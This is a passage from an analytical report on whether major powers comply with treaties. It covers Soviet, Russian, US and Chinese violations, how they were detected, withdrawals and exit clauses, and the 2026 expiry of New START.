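The treaty probably constrained governments, at least for a short time, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Matching cannot rule out hidden motives, and this comparison stops one year after signing. Von Stein found that restrictions became somewhat more common again after about two years.

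Researchers cannot assign treaties to countries at random, so some instead randomly vary what they tell people in surveys. Simmons describes experiments by the political scientist Michael Tomz in which people were much more likely to oppose a policy if they were told that it violated international law. This is some evidence that a legal promise creates pressure at home, although Simmons warns that survey answers do not translate easily into votes.

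### Do major powers violate more often than other states?

Legal scholars sometimes write that there is no evidence that the permanent members of the Security Council break international law more often than other states. This claim is not very informative, because it usually rests on case histories of invasions and vetoes. These record well-known breaches, but not how often the same states complied or how often comparable states broke the law.

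A violation rate is the number of violations divided by the number of occasions on which a state could have committed one. The United States, with forces stationed around the world, has far more occasions to break the ban on the use of force than Iceland has, so a simple count of unlawful attacks would make it look much worse. A rate based on all its treaty duties would make it look nearly perfect, because thousands of those duties are routine ones on subjects such as aviation and post. Neither figure would single out the cases in which complying meant giving up something the state wanted.

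The number of recorded violations also depends on who decides what counts as one. Permanent members can veto Security Council findings against themselves, and most have not accepted the ICJ's general jurisdiction, so official records probably miss many of their breaches. But journalists and rival governments watch them more closely than they watch small states, which raises the number of breaches reported.

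In *Compliance with International Law in a Dynamic Equilibrium* (2026), Dothan, Kovac and Spruk tried to measure compliance through votes in the UN General Assembly. They argue that democracies generally obey international law when they deal with one another, partly because they care more about future benefits and therefore about their reputations. They also argue that autocracies violate it more often, and that violations spread because states that deal with a violator are tempted to respond in kind.

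To test this, they identified 188 resolutions on violations of international law between 1946 and 2023 and used 75 of them in their main analysis. They counted a vote for a resolution as compliance. They measured how much each voting state differed from the violator in the rule of law, political stability and democracy. A one-unit increase in this distance was associated with a 4.5 percentage point increase in the chance of a vote to condemn, or 2.1 points after they added more controls.

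These votes show how governments respond to other states' conduct, not whether they keep their own treaties. A government could vote to condemn every invasion by others and still launch one itself. Contagion may also explain little of the link between similar regimes, which often share allies, donors and enemies. Any of these could explain why they decline to condemn each other.

The results on regime type are inconsistent. In one set of models, distance from the violator affected the votes of democracies but had no clear effect on those of autocracies. In another, which used a more elaborate compliance score, it mattered for both. But Dothan and colleagues built that score partly from the same measure of distance, so some of the correlation is automatic.

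Russia, Israel and North Korea appear most often as violators in the data of Dothan and colleagues. But this ranking counts resolutions, and a single war can produce many. About 15 per cent of the resolutions concern Ukraine, and one on the 2022 invasion appears twice in the sample they print. That sample lists France and the United Kingdom for the Suez crisis of 1956 and China for the Korean War, but never the United States, even though the General Assembly deplored the US invasions of Grenada in 1983 and Panama in 1989. The ranking cannot establish which major power violates international law most often, or whether major powers do so more than other states.

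### From many states to two or three

An average compliance rate can hide violations by the states that matter most. Suppose a treaty has 133 parties, as many as there were countries in the IMF data, and all five permanent members of the Security Council break it while everyone else complies. The compliance rate would be 96 per cent, but a treaty meant to limit the largest arsenals would still have failed.

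Some findings seem to favour agreements among a few powers. Hoffman's team found larger effects for treaties that came out of smaller forums, and Poirier, writing in Nautilus, puts the advantage at fewer than about five countries. But one of Poirier's explanations is that small groups may already be like-minded, and China, Russia and the United States are hardly that. Similarly, *Network Context and the Effectiveness of International Agreements* reports that defence agreements between two states, which cover such things as joint exercises and the sharing of secrets, produce more cooperation when both partners have close ties to the same third countries. Rivals with separate alliances have fewer such ties.

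The success of trade treaties may also depend on a major power wanting them. Broner, Martin and colleagues (2025) found that dominant powers encourage treaty-making and that treaties tend to come before growth in trade between two countries. The success of treaties that such a power supports may be weak evidence that treaties meant to restrain it would work.

In a treaty between two or three rivals, what each party does also depends heavily on what the others do. If two powers each had a 90 per cent chance of keeping a treaty for ten years, and neither reacted to the other, the chance that both would keep it would be 81 per cent. With three powers, it would be 73 per cent. Real rivals do react to each other, as in the repeated game, so the true figures could be higher or lower. A compliance rate averaged over a hundred states does not measure how strongly two particular rivals would react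 to each other.

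## What happens when a major power is caught cheating on a treaty?

Case histories show how rivals react when a major power breaks a treaty, although they cover only the violations that someone discovered.

*Compliance Mechanisms for Disarmament Treaties* (Dorn and Scott, 2000) reports that governments have very seldom openly violated the disarmament treaties they joined since 1945. Even North Korea, while refusing nuclear inspectors access in the 1990s, made excuses and claimed full compliance. Someone else therefore has to establish the breach. Dorn and Scott would give this job to an impartial body, because an accusation from an unfriendly government carries less weight. Major powers have resisted the idea. During the negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States insisted that members should not vote on whether a party was complying.

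### Soviet biological weapons

The United States renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and Britain proposed a treaty to ban them. The British draft also prohibited research and provided for on-site inspections, but the United States and the Soviet Union dropped both provisions when they negotiated the final text (Leitenberg 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its parties to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons and requires them to destroy any they have. A party that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

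At the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, its leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. Ministries and a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat ran 40 to 50 facilities, and the military tested weapons on an island in the Aral Sea. Seven or eight plants were kept ready to start making thousands of tons of agents within a year if war with the United States seemed likely.

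The Soviet motive is still unclear. The Soviet delivery systems could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, so Leitenberg thinks the targets would have been in Europe and China. After 1969, American intelligence used a double agent to tell the Soviet Union, falsely, that the United States was secretly continuing its own programme. A history by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas allowed that this deception may have reinforced Soviet suspicions, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. But Leitenberg also interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists, and concluded that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the treaty.

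The first visible sign came in 1979, when a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax through an exhaust vent that was missing its filter. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, Soviet reports counted 96 cases and 66 deaths, and officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government first reported Soviet violations of the convention to Congress in January 1984. It had no detailed account from a senior insider until the director of one of the main research facilities defected to Britain in October 1989, more than 14 years after the convention took effect.

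Senior US and British officials pressed the Soviet government up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991 to close its biological weapons programme. Politburo documents prove that Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme, but he repeatedly denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and promised to abolish it, yet left the officers who ran it in their posts. That September, after more people defected, Russia agreed to open its military laboratories to the United States and Britain. Russian negotiators then stalled until the talks ended in 1996.

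Western aid helped convert Biopreparat's sites to civilian work, which gave outsiders access to them, but the three main military laboratories stayed closed. The State Department (2025) judges that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it and still has an offensive programme. The Russian government denies this, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*. Leitenberg and Zilinskas were more cautious than the State Department, because outsiders do not know what the military laboratories have done since 1992.

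### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed large early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outwards. A radar deep inside the country could also guide interceptor missiles and so help to defend the whole territory. The Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, more than 465 miles from the nearest border and facing across 2,500 miles of Soviet land.

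The Soviet Union seems to have chosen the unlawful site to save money. According to *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) by the arms control analyst Michael Krepon, which draws on a book by two former Soviet experts, a lawful site in the far north had harsh weather and no infrastructure. The defence minister and the General Staff preferred to build further south, where the government could say that the radar was for tracking objects in space.

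An American satellite spotted the Soviet radar in July 1983, after several years of construction. Clouds and long Arctic nights had helped hide it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. The Reagan administration could not agree on a response. Pentagon officials wanted the United States to commit "offsetting violations", while the government's arms control agency wanted to settle old charges before signing new treaties. The agency's director acknowledged that Soviet violations had not yet harmed American security.

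Soviet officials knew that the Krasnoyarsk radar violated the ABM Treaty well before they admitted it. In December 1986, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev wrote in an internal note, which George Washington University has made public, that the radar contradicted the treaty. In July 1988, the Foreign Ministry's chief arms control expert was still insisting that the radar was for tracking space objects. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported that he offered to dismantle it if the United States would observe the treaty for another nine or ten years.

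The United States refused to bargain and made dismantling the radar a condition for a treaty on strategic weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. Gorbachev dropped his conditions in September 1989. A month later his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", openly violated the treaty. He implied that the military had misled the country's leaders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). Katayev's note makes that excuse less convincing for the last three years of denials. Soviet workers began taking the radar down in May 1990, before it had operated.

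### Russia's 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Both sides complied at first and had destroyed 2,692 missiles between them by June 1991, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* (2019). Inspectors from each side counted the other's missiles, watched their destruction and monitored certain factories. For the first three years they could make up to 20 visits a year at short notice. Inspections ended in May 2001, and each side then had to rely on satellites and other intelligence.

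Russia probably began developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* explains how Russia disguised its tests. The INF Treaty allowed a state to test a missile to ranges over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher if the missile was intended for ships or aircraft. Russia first tested the 9M729 to well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then to under 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Each test could pass as lawful, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range.

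US intelligence noticed suspicious Russian activity as early as 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). The Obama administration raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and accused it publicly in July 2014. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* suggests that the delay may have occurred because analysts disagreed about what the Russian missile could do, or because Russia did not fire it beyond 500 kilometres until 2012 or 2013.

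Russia began to deploy the missile in December 2016. It did not acknowledge the missile until the United States published the weapon's Russian designation in late 2017, and then claimed that its range was within the treaty's limit. Russia also accused the United States of placing launchers in Romania that could fire banned missiles. In January 2019, Russian diplomats proposed that each side demonstrate its disputed equipment to the other, but the United States insisted that Russia destroy the missiles. Russia then showed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés, but the display could not establish the missile's range. The treaty ended that August, after the United States withdrew.

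Much of the public case against Russia came from American intelligence, although the NATO allies endorsed it in December 2018. Later evidence also supports it. Ukrainian officials told Reuters in October 2025 that Russia had fired 9M729 missiles at Ukraine and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres.

### Late destruction of chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, gave states ten years to destroy their stocks and allowed one extension, to 29 April 2012 at the latest. By that final deadline, the United States had destroyed about 90 per cent of the roughly 30,000 tons it had declared, and Russia about 60 per cent of its roughly 40,000 tons. Both governments had declared their weapons and reported their progress, so nobody had to uncover the breach.

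In *Indisputable Violations*, the law professor and former Pentagon arms control lawyer David Koplow (2013) includes the American delay among three US breaches so clear that the government could offer no legal defence. He blames the missed deadline partly on mismanagement. Congress also forbade the army to move the weapons across state lines, so it could not bring them together at a few large plants. Some communities feared toxic smoke, and Congress required the army to develop alternatives to incineration for two sites that held about a tenth of the stock. American diplomats avoided the word "breach" and said only that the country had been "unable to meet the deadline".

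Russia and the United States were both late in destroying their chemical weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Nearly all other parties accepted the delay calmly, and Iran was the main exception. The old munitions gave neither country a military advantage, and both kept destroying them. Russia finished in September 2017, more than five years late, and the United States in July 2023, more than eleven years late.

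Some doubts about compliance remained after the declared stocks were destroyed. In February 2026, European governments reported that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in prison in 2024, had been killed with epibatidine, a toxin from poison dart frogs. Giordano notes in *Breaking (Bad) Biotech* that governments have treated the poisoning as a violation of the chemical weapons treaty. Stricker (2026) wants the treaty's members to inspect suspect Russian facilities and suspend Russia's voting rights if it refuses.

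Koplow also examined the United States' deliberate failure to pay its UN dues. The UN Charter obliges members to pay the dues the General Assembly sets, but Congress and successive presidents have withheld money to protest UN decisions or force reforms. The American debt reached a record $1.58 billion in 1998. The UN then agreed to lower future US dues, and the United States agreed to pay off its debt.

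A member that falls two years behind on its UN dues is supposed to lose its vote in the General Assembly. The Soviet Union approached that limit in 1964, and the United States demanded the penalty. After the Soviet Union threatened to leave the UN, the Assembly avoided the decision by holding no recorded votes in its 1964–65 session. The United States gave way in 1965 and said it reserved the same right to make exceptions.

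Koplow argues that violating treaties damages America's reputation and may encourage other states to break the rules. But he found no significant erosion of the treaties he studied, and he thought most other states that were behind on their payments were short of money rather than copying the United States.

### CFC-11 from eastern China

The Montreal Protocol required its members to stop producing CFC-11 for nearly all uses by 2010. Manufacturers had used this chemical, which destroys the ozone layer, to make insulating foam. Reported production was close to zero from 2006, so emissions should have kept falling as old foam and equipment slowly leaked their remaining CFC-11.

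Montzka and colleagues, in *An Unexpected and Persistent Increase in Global Emissions of Ozone-Depleting CFC-11* (2018), used air measurements from remote sites around the world to estimate that emissions had instead increased by about 13,000 tonnes a year after 2012, give or take 5,000. They thought someone was probably producing the chemical in secret. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam makers, and eighteen companies in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11.

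Stations in South Korea and Japan helped scientists locate the source. When the wind blew from China, they recorded pulses of polluted air, which scientists traced to their origin using computer models of the weather. *Increase in CFC-11 Emissions from Eastern China Based on Atmospheric Observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) found that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Eastern China's increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. Scientists could not trace the rest, partly because large areas of the world have no suitable stations nearby.

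Chinese authorities inspected more than 1,000 foam companies in 2018. *A Decline in Emissions of CFC-11 and Related Chemicals from Eastern China* (Park and colleagues, 2021) found that CFC-11 emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year by 2019, roughly 10,000 tonnes less than in 2014–2017 and somewhat below their level before the rise. Global emissions dropped by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019.

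The inspections may not explain the whole decline. Emissions of two related chemicals that can escape during CFC-11 production had started to fall one to two years earlier. Park and colleagues infer that production declined during 2017 and 2018, so some of the drop may have come before scientists exposed the problem in May 2018.

### How long detection took

| Violation | Rule | How others learned of it | Time to discovery | What followed |
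|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | No biological weapons | Anthrax leak in 1979, defector in 1989 | 4 years to the first sign, 14 to an insider's account | Admission in 1992, but the United States says the programme continues |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Early-warning radars only on the borders, facing outwards | US satellite in 1983 | About 4 years | Admission in 1989, dismantling from 1990 |
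| Russia's 9M729 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | US intelligence from 2008 | Up to 6 years from the first tests to a public accusation | Denial, deployment and the end of the treaty in 2019 |
| US and Russian chemical weapons | Destruction of all stocks by April 2012 | Both states' own reports | None | Russia finished in 2017, the United States in 2023 |
| CFC-11 in eastern China | No production for nearly all uses after 2010 | Air measurements, published in 2018 | About 5 years | Emissions back to their earlier level by 2019 |

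Delays continued after discovery, and the longer they last, the more a country gains by cheating. The United States waited about five years after its first suspicions before it confronted Russia over the 9M729 missile. Russian officials then asked for more information to work out how the Americans had found out. A government that accuses another may therefore have to choose between persuading its allies and protecting its intelligence sources. In the case of the Krasnoyarsk radar, the United States could describe an enormous building at a known location, but six years still passed between its discovery and the Soviet admission.

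These delays probably make detection look better than it is, because the table omits violations that nobody has found. Other suspected violations remain unproven. The State Department believes that China had an offensive biological weapons programme from the early 1950s until at least the late 1980s. China joined the convention in 1984 and has never admitted to it.

### Why some violations ended

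Gorbachev's government faced accusations over the Krasnoyarsk radar and the biological weapons programme at about the same time. It gave up the radar but kept the weapons programme. The comparison is unusually informative because the leader and the period were the same.

The Americans could photograph the radar, but a biological weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory. The radar had saved some construction costs but was unfinished, so the Soviet military lost no working weapon by giving it up. The biological programme was large and had powerful supporters in the armed forces. The United States also refused to conclude the START treaty on strategic weapons, which Gorbachev wanted, until the Soviet Union dealt with the radar. It apparently set no such condition for the biological programme, which was still running when the two countries signed START in July 1991.

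Leitenberg gives more weight to domestic politics. Soviet military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev, and in 1990 and 1991 he was losing control of the country. This is compatible with the other explanation, because a weak leader needs a stronger reason to confront his own generals.

A state may want a treaty to survive because it restrains the other side, yet still violate it. Coats, the US director of national intelligence, believed that Russia wanted the INF Treaty to keep limiting the United States while Russia secretly built banned missiles. A violator has reason to stop only if it values the treaty more than the violation and expects the treaty to end if it keeps cheating.

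By 2018, neither the United States nor Russia valued the INF Treaty enough to preserve it. Russia had talked of leaving since the mid-2000s because China and other neighbours were building the kind of missiles Russia had given up. President Trump also cited China's missiles when he announced that the United States would withdraw. Krepon suspects that Russian generals wanted to recover what Gorbachev had conceded in 1987, though he calls this speculation. Russia's new missiles could strike most of Europe, so the threat to end the treaty gave it little reason to destroy them.

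The five cases cannot show which factor mattered most, because the radar, the late destruction of chemical weapons and the CFC-11 production were all hard to deny once others knew of them, brought the government little benefit and involved treaties the state still wanted. Outside pressure did not make a major power give up a violation of great military value in any of the five cases. Major powers did destroy valuable weapons in the INF Treaty's early years, but under an agreement that also removed the other side's missiles.

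### Violations by companies

The other four breaches were acts or failures of governments, but private companies made and used the CFC-11. The Montreal Protocol limits a country's total production of such chemicals, so companies that break their own country's law can put the state in breach. Foreigners cannot easily tell whether officials knew and looked away. They can learn more from how the government reacts once the violation is exposed. China's government gained little from cheaper foam and had good reason to end the embarrassment, while Russia had developed the 9M729 missile itself and never stopped defending it.

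The money and expertise that the managerial school recommends may help a government that cannot control its companies, but they will not change the mind of a government that ordered the violation.

A government may also want to comply but lack the authority to make others do so. Koplow's example is the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, which requires the police to tell arrested foreigners that they may contact their consulate. The US government has good reason to uphold this rule, which it relies on to protect Americans abroad. Its consular officers made 9,500 prison visits in 2010. Yet American police fail to inform foreigners dozens of times a year, mostly because state and local forces make the arrests and many officers have never heard of the treaty. The State Department cannot make the police read its guidance, though it has distributed more than a million sets of briefing materials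 and 70,000 pocket cards.

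## How do major powers leave treaties, and what does leaving cost them?

A government that no longer wants a treaty can usually leave it lawfully, with public notice, instead of cheating.

### How exit clauses work

The strictest exit clauses ban withdrawal for the first few years. No party could give notice of leaving the Paris Agreement on climate change until three years after it took effect, and then had to wait at least another year to leave. Arms control treaties usually have no such initial ban, and their "extraordinary events" clauses let the departing state judge its own reasons.

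Notice periods for leaving a treaty vary widely. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) compared 86 agreements. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts a four-month period at the 28th percentile of that sample, so roughly seven in ten of the agreements require longer. The three months required by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and by New START, the last treaty to limit US and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, are therefore short by general standards.

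A notice period helps the other parties less when the departing state can quickly do what the treaty banned. The United States installed its first long-range missile interceptor in 2004, two years after it left the ABM Treaty. But after the INF Treaty ended, it took only 16 days to test a ground-launched missile that the treaty had banned.

### Withdrawals by the United States and Russia

| State and treaty | Notice | Exit | Main stated reason |
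|---|---|---|---|
| United States, ABM Treaty | December 2001 | June 2002 | Need for defences against terrorists and smaller hostile states |
| United States, INF Treaty | February 2019 | August 2019 | Russia's 9M729 missile |
| United States, Paris Agreement | November 2019 | November 2020 | Unfair economic burden |
| United States, Open Skies Treaty | May 2020 | November 2020 | Russian limits on observation flights |
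| Russia, Open Skies Treaty | June 2021 | December 2021 | The US exit |
| Russia, Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe | June 2023 | November 2023 | NATO's enlargement |
| United States, Paris Agreement again | January 2025 | January 2026 | Unfair economic burden |

Leaving the ABM Treaty seemed at first to do the United States little harm. Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russia's security. In May 2002, before the withdrawal took effect, he and President George W. Bush signed the Moscow Treaty, which reduced both countries' strategic nuclear forces. The day after it took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 agreement that would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads but had never entered into force.

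Russia later developed new nuclear weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone. Putin has said they are meant to counter American missile defences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). He had an interest in blaming Washington for weapons his generals may have wanted anyway, but the ABM Treaty's negotiators had feared this kind of race between missile defences and weapons that can get past them.

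After the INF Treaty ended, Russia promised not to deploy the banned types of missile unless the United States did. This promise was doubtful from the start, since Russia had already deployed the 9M729. Russia abandoned the promise in August 2025, citing American deployments.

The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let its parties fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The United States complained that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near its border with Georgia, and later withdrew. Russia then asked the remaining parties to promise not to pass their photographs to Washington, and withdrew too when it did not get the assurances it wanted. The treaty still operates among the other members, but it no longer covers the United States and Russia, whose forces it had done the most to make visible.

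The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, limited tanks, artillery and combat aircraft. Its members agreed on an updated version in 1999, but NATO countries refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in 2007, although the treaty has no suspension clause. By the time Russia formally left in November 2023, it had not met any of the treaty's main obligations for almost 16 years. The NATO members then suspended the treaty as well.

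In the same month, Russia revoked its ratification of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. It said it was copying the United States, which signed the treaty but never ratified it. The treaty has never entered into force because it still lacks several required ratifications, so its ban was not binding on Russia before the revocation. As a signatory, Russia still has a limited duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

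### The Paris Agreement

President Trump announced the first American exit from the Paris Agreement in June 2017. Because of the agreement's waiting period, the United States could not leave until 4 November 2020, the day after Trump lost the presidential election. Joe Biden brought the country back three and a half months later, on 19 February 2021. The waiting period had expired by Trump's second term, so the next exit took only a year. The official UN notification, *United States of America* (2025), dates that exit to 27 January 2026.

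The American exit from the Paris Agreement removed few legal duties. The agreement requires each party to submit a plan for its emissions but does not bind it to meet its target. In October 2026, a UN assessment projected 2.6 °C of warming by 2100 if countries do everything they promise, 0.1 °C more than the projection a year earlier. Borenstein (2026) reports in *UN projections say world is losing ground* that the assessment attributes the increase to the American exit and to revised figures for past emissions.

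The same assessment found that US emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, because demand for electricity grew and coal power revived. The United States was a party to the Paris Agreement throughout 2025, so membership did not prevent the increase. This makes it hard to blame later increases on the exit alone.

### Congress and the courts

Domestic institutions have done little to stop American exits. Thirty-two members of the House sued Bush over the ABM Treaty, but a federal judge dismissed the case. Congress later required the president to wait 120 days before giving notice under the Open Skies Treaty, but the Trump administration ignored the law, arguing that it was unconstitutional. Congress had more success in the 1980s, when it held Reagan to the traditional reading of the ABM Treaty. It could do so partly because it controlled the money for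 the tests, whereas a president needs no money to give notice.

### New START: suspension without withdrawal

New START took effect in 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Twice a year, each side told the other how many warheads it had deployed. Inspectors could visit a base, choose a missile and count the warheads on it. The two countries paused inspections in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia later refused to resume them.

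On 28 February 2023, Russia formally notified the United States that it was suspending New START. Putin said that Russia would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and brought France and the United Kingdom into arms control talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. Russia could have withdrawn with three months' notice. By suspending instead, it kept its forces hidden while the United States remained bound by the treaty's limits. Russia promised to observe those limits too.

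The United States considered the suspension invalid and took countermeasures. It stopped sending Russia its data in March 2023 and its notifications of missile movements in June, according to the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025). It did not respond by exceeding the treaty's limits. Its last published count, for March 2023, was 1,419 warheads.

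Russia's compliance is less certain. In the last data exchange, in September 2022, it declared 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. The State Department had "high confidence" that Russia carried out no large-scale activity above the limits in 2024, but thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of the year. Without inspections, the department could not settle the question. It also judged that Russia's conduct did not threaten US national security.

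Both countries thus seem to have kept roughly to the limits for three years without inspections. This is encouraging for treaties between rivals, although complying may have been easy. Both had planned their forces assuming the limits would hold, and expanding those forces would have been expensive. Satellites and other intelligence could also detect a large violation, though not the addition of a few warheads to existing missiles.

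### After New START

New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed only one extension of up to five years, which the two countries had used in 2021. Letting it expire was neither a breach nor a withdrawal, so a count of violations and withdrawals would not include the end of the last legal limits on the two largest nuclear arsenals.

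In September 2025, Putin had offered to keep to New START's limits for another year, without verification, if the United States did the same. Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied. On the day the treaty expired, he called instead for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". American officials objected that the treaty had left out Russia's many short-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. China refused to take part in disarmament talks, arguing that the two larger powers should make cuts first (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*).

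On 11 February, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would respect the old limits only as long as the United States did. Later that month, a State Department official said he knew of no "gentlemen's agreement" to do so (*State Department Official*). A source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that, by August, the two governments were holding no talks on the subject and Russia saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

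Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They promised a "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" but set no limits on weapons. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the five permanent members of the Security Council have held a nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament. Negotiations on a new treaty had not begun by December.

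The United States and Russia could now each expand their deployed nuclear arsenals quickly. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that both arsenals could nearly double if each country fully loaded every missile and bomber, though it considers this highly unlikely. The United States could load weapons onto bombers within days or weeks and add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months. Adding 400 to its land-based missiles would take longer. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. Without data exchanges, each government may have to plan for the worst case.

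### The American withdrawals of January 2026

On 7 January 2026, Trump ordered US agencies to withdraw from 66 international bodies. The official text, the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), lists 35 bodies outside the United Nations and 31 inside it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) describes these bodies as no longer serving American interests.

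Despite that title, most of the 66 are not organisations, conventions or treaties, as the law professor Jean Galbraith explains in Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026). Some are informal groups, such as the Global Counterterrorism Forum. Most of the UN bodies are parts of the UN that the United States does not join separately. For UN bodies, the order defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding "to the extent permitted by law". The United States remains a UN member and still owes its regular dues.

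The order covers the International Law Commission, whose articles set out when a state has breached its obligations and how other states may respond, and the UN Register of Conventional Arms, to which governments voluntarily report their arms transfers. It covers no treaty that limits weapons.

The most important treaty on the list is the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, to which every other country belongs. Trump's order did not itself end US membership. The United States gave formal notice on 27 February 2026 and will leave a year later, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). A state that leaves the convention also leaves its protocols, as Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* explains. A future president would therefore have to rejoin the convention before returning to the Paris Agreement. Galbraith thinks the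 president could rejoin by relying on the Senate's 1992 approval, but nobody has tested this.

Trump had already begun several other withdrawals in 2025, including from the World Health Organization. More have followed, and on 28 September 2026 the United States gave notice that it would leave the Council of Europe's anti-corruption group, which it had joined in 2000, according to the Chinese news site 环球网 (*“美国将退出”！已正式通知欧洲委员会*, 2026).

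### What leaving costs

Across 493 international organisations, states withdrew only about 200 times in the seven decades after 1945. States were more likely to leave when their foreign policy had diverged from that of other members, or when other members had already left. Russia's departure from the Open Skies Treaty fits both patterns. Nationalism at home was a weak predictor of withdrawal.

Leaving a treaty can harm the departing state, and Helfer (2005) warns in *Exiting Treaties* that it may also discredit the institution in the eyes of other states. The most direct harm to the departing state is the loss of what the treaty provided. When the United States left the Open Skies Treaty, it gave up its own observation flights over Russia, though its satellites made this a smaller loss than it would have been for most members.

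A departing state may also find it harder to make new agreements. Schmidt, a political scientist, tested this with data on all treaties registered with the United Nations. After a withdrawal, the treaty's other members ratified fewer agreements with the state that had left. States outside the treaty did not react in the same way, though they could see the withdrawal too. This suggests that governments respond to being let down themselves rather than to damage to the departing state's general reputation.

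Most withdrawals affected later cooperation only on the same subject, much as Downs and Jones would expect, but withdrawals from security and economic agreements also reduced cooperation on other subjects. Prominent exits did more damage than obscure ones. Schmidt's main case is France's withdrawal in 1966 from the NATO agreement on the status of foreign troops. The other members already knew that France intended to leave, so they learned little about France from the exit itself.

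These averages cover many countries and may not apply to the strongest. Russia signed the Moscow Treaty with the United States while the Americans were leaving the ABM Treaty, and signed New START with them eight years later. States can punish a major power by refusing to deal with it, but only if they can do without its cooperation, and Russia had no substitute for the United States in nuclear arms control.

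### Do exit clauses weaken treaties?

The usual defence of exit clauses is that governments would refuse to join a treaty without one, even though a promise that a state may cancel at six months' notice seems worth less than one it must keep. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) compares an exit clause to insurance because it lets a state leave if other members do, or if conditions change.

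Suppose a government values a treaty at 10 in normal circumstances and at −30 if a rival outside the treaty catches up, which it thinks has a 30 per cent chance. If the government can't leave, the treaty's expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, so the government stays out. If leaving early would limit the loss to 5, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5, and the government joins.

However, the other parties bear the risk of that exit. A longer notice period protects them but makes the right to withdraw less useful to a state that wants to leave. *The Breakdown of International Treaties* (2025) considers escape clauses as another way to overcome opposition to a treaty. These clauses typically let a state suspend certain duties temporarily without leaving.

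An exit clause offers little to a state that still benefits from mutual restraint. In the repeated game described earlier, a state with a discount factor of 0.6 earns 7.5 by complying and 6.5 by cheating for one period before its rival notices. If it leaves openly and its rival stops complying at once, it earns only 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5, so it would rather cheat than leave. The Soviet Union could have withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention with three months' notice, but it secretly violated the treaty instead, which kept the other parties bound.

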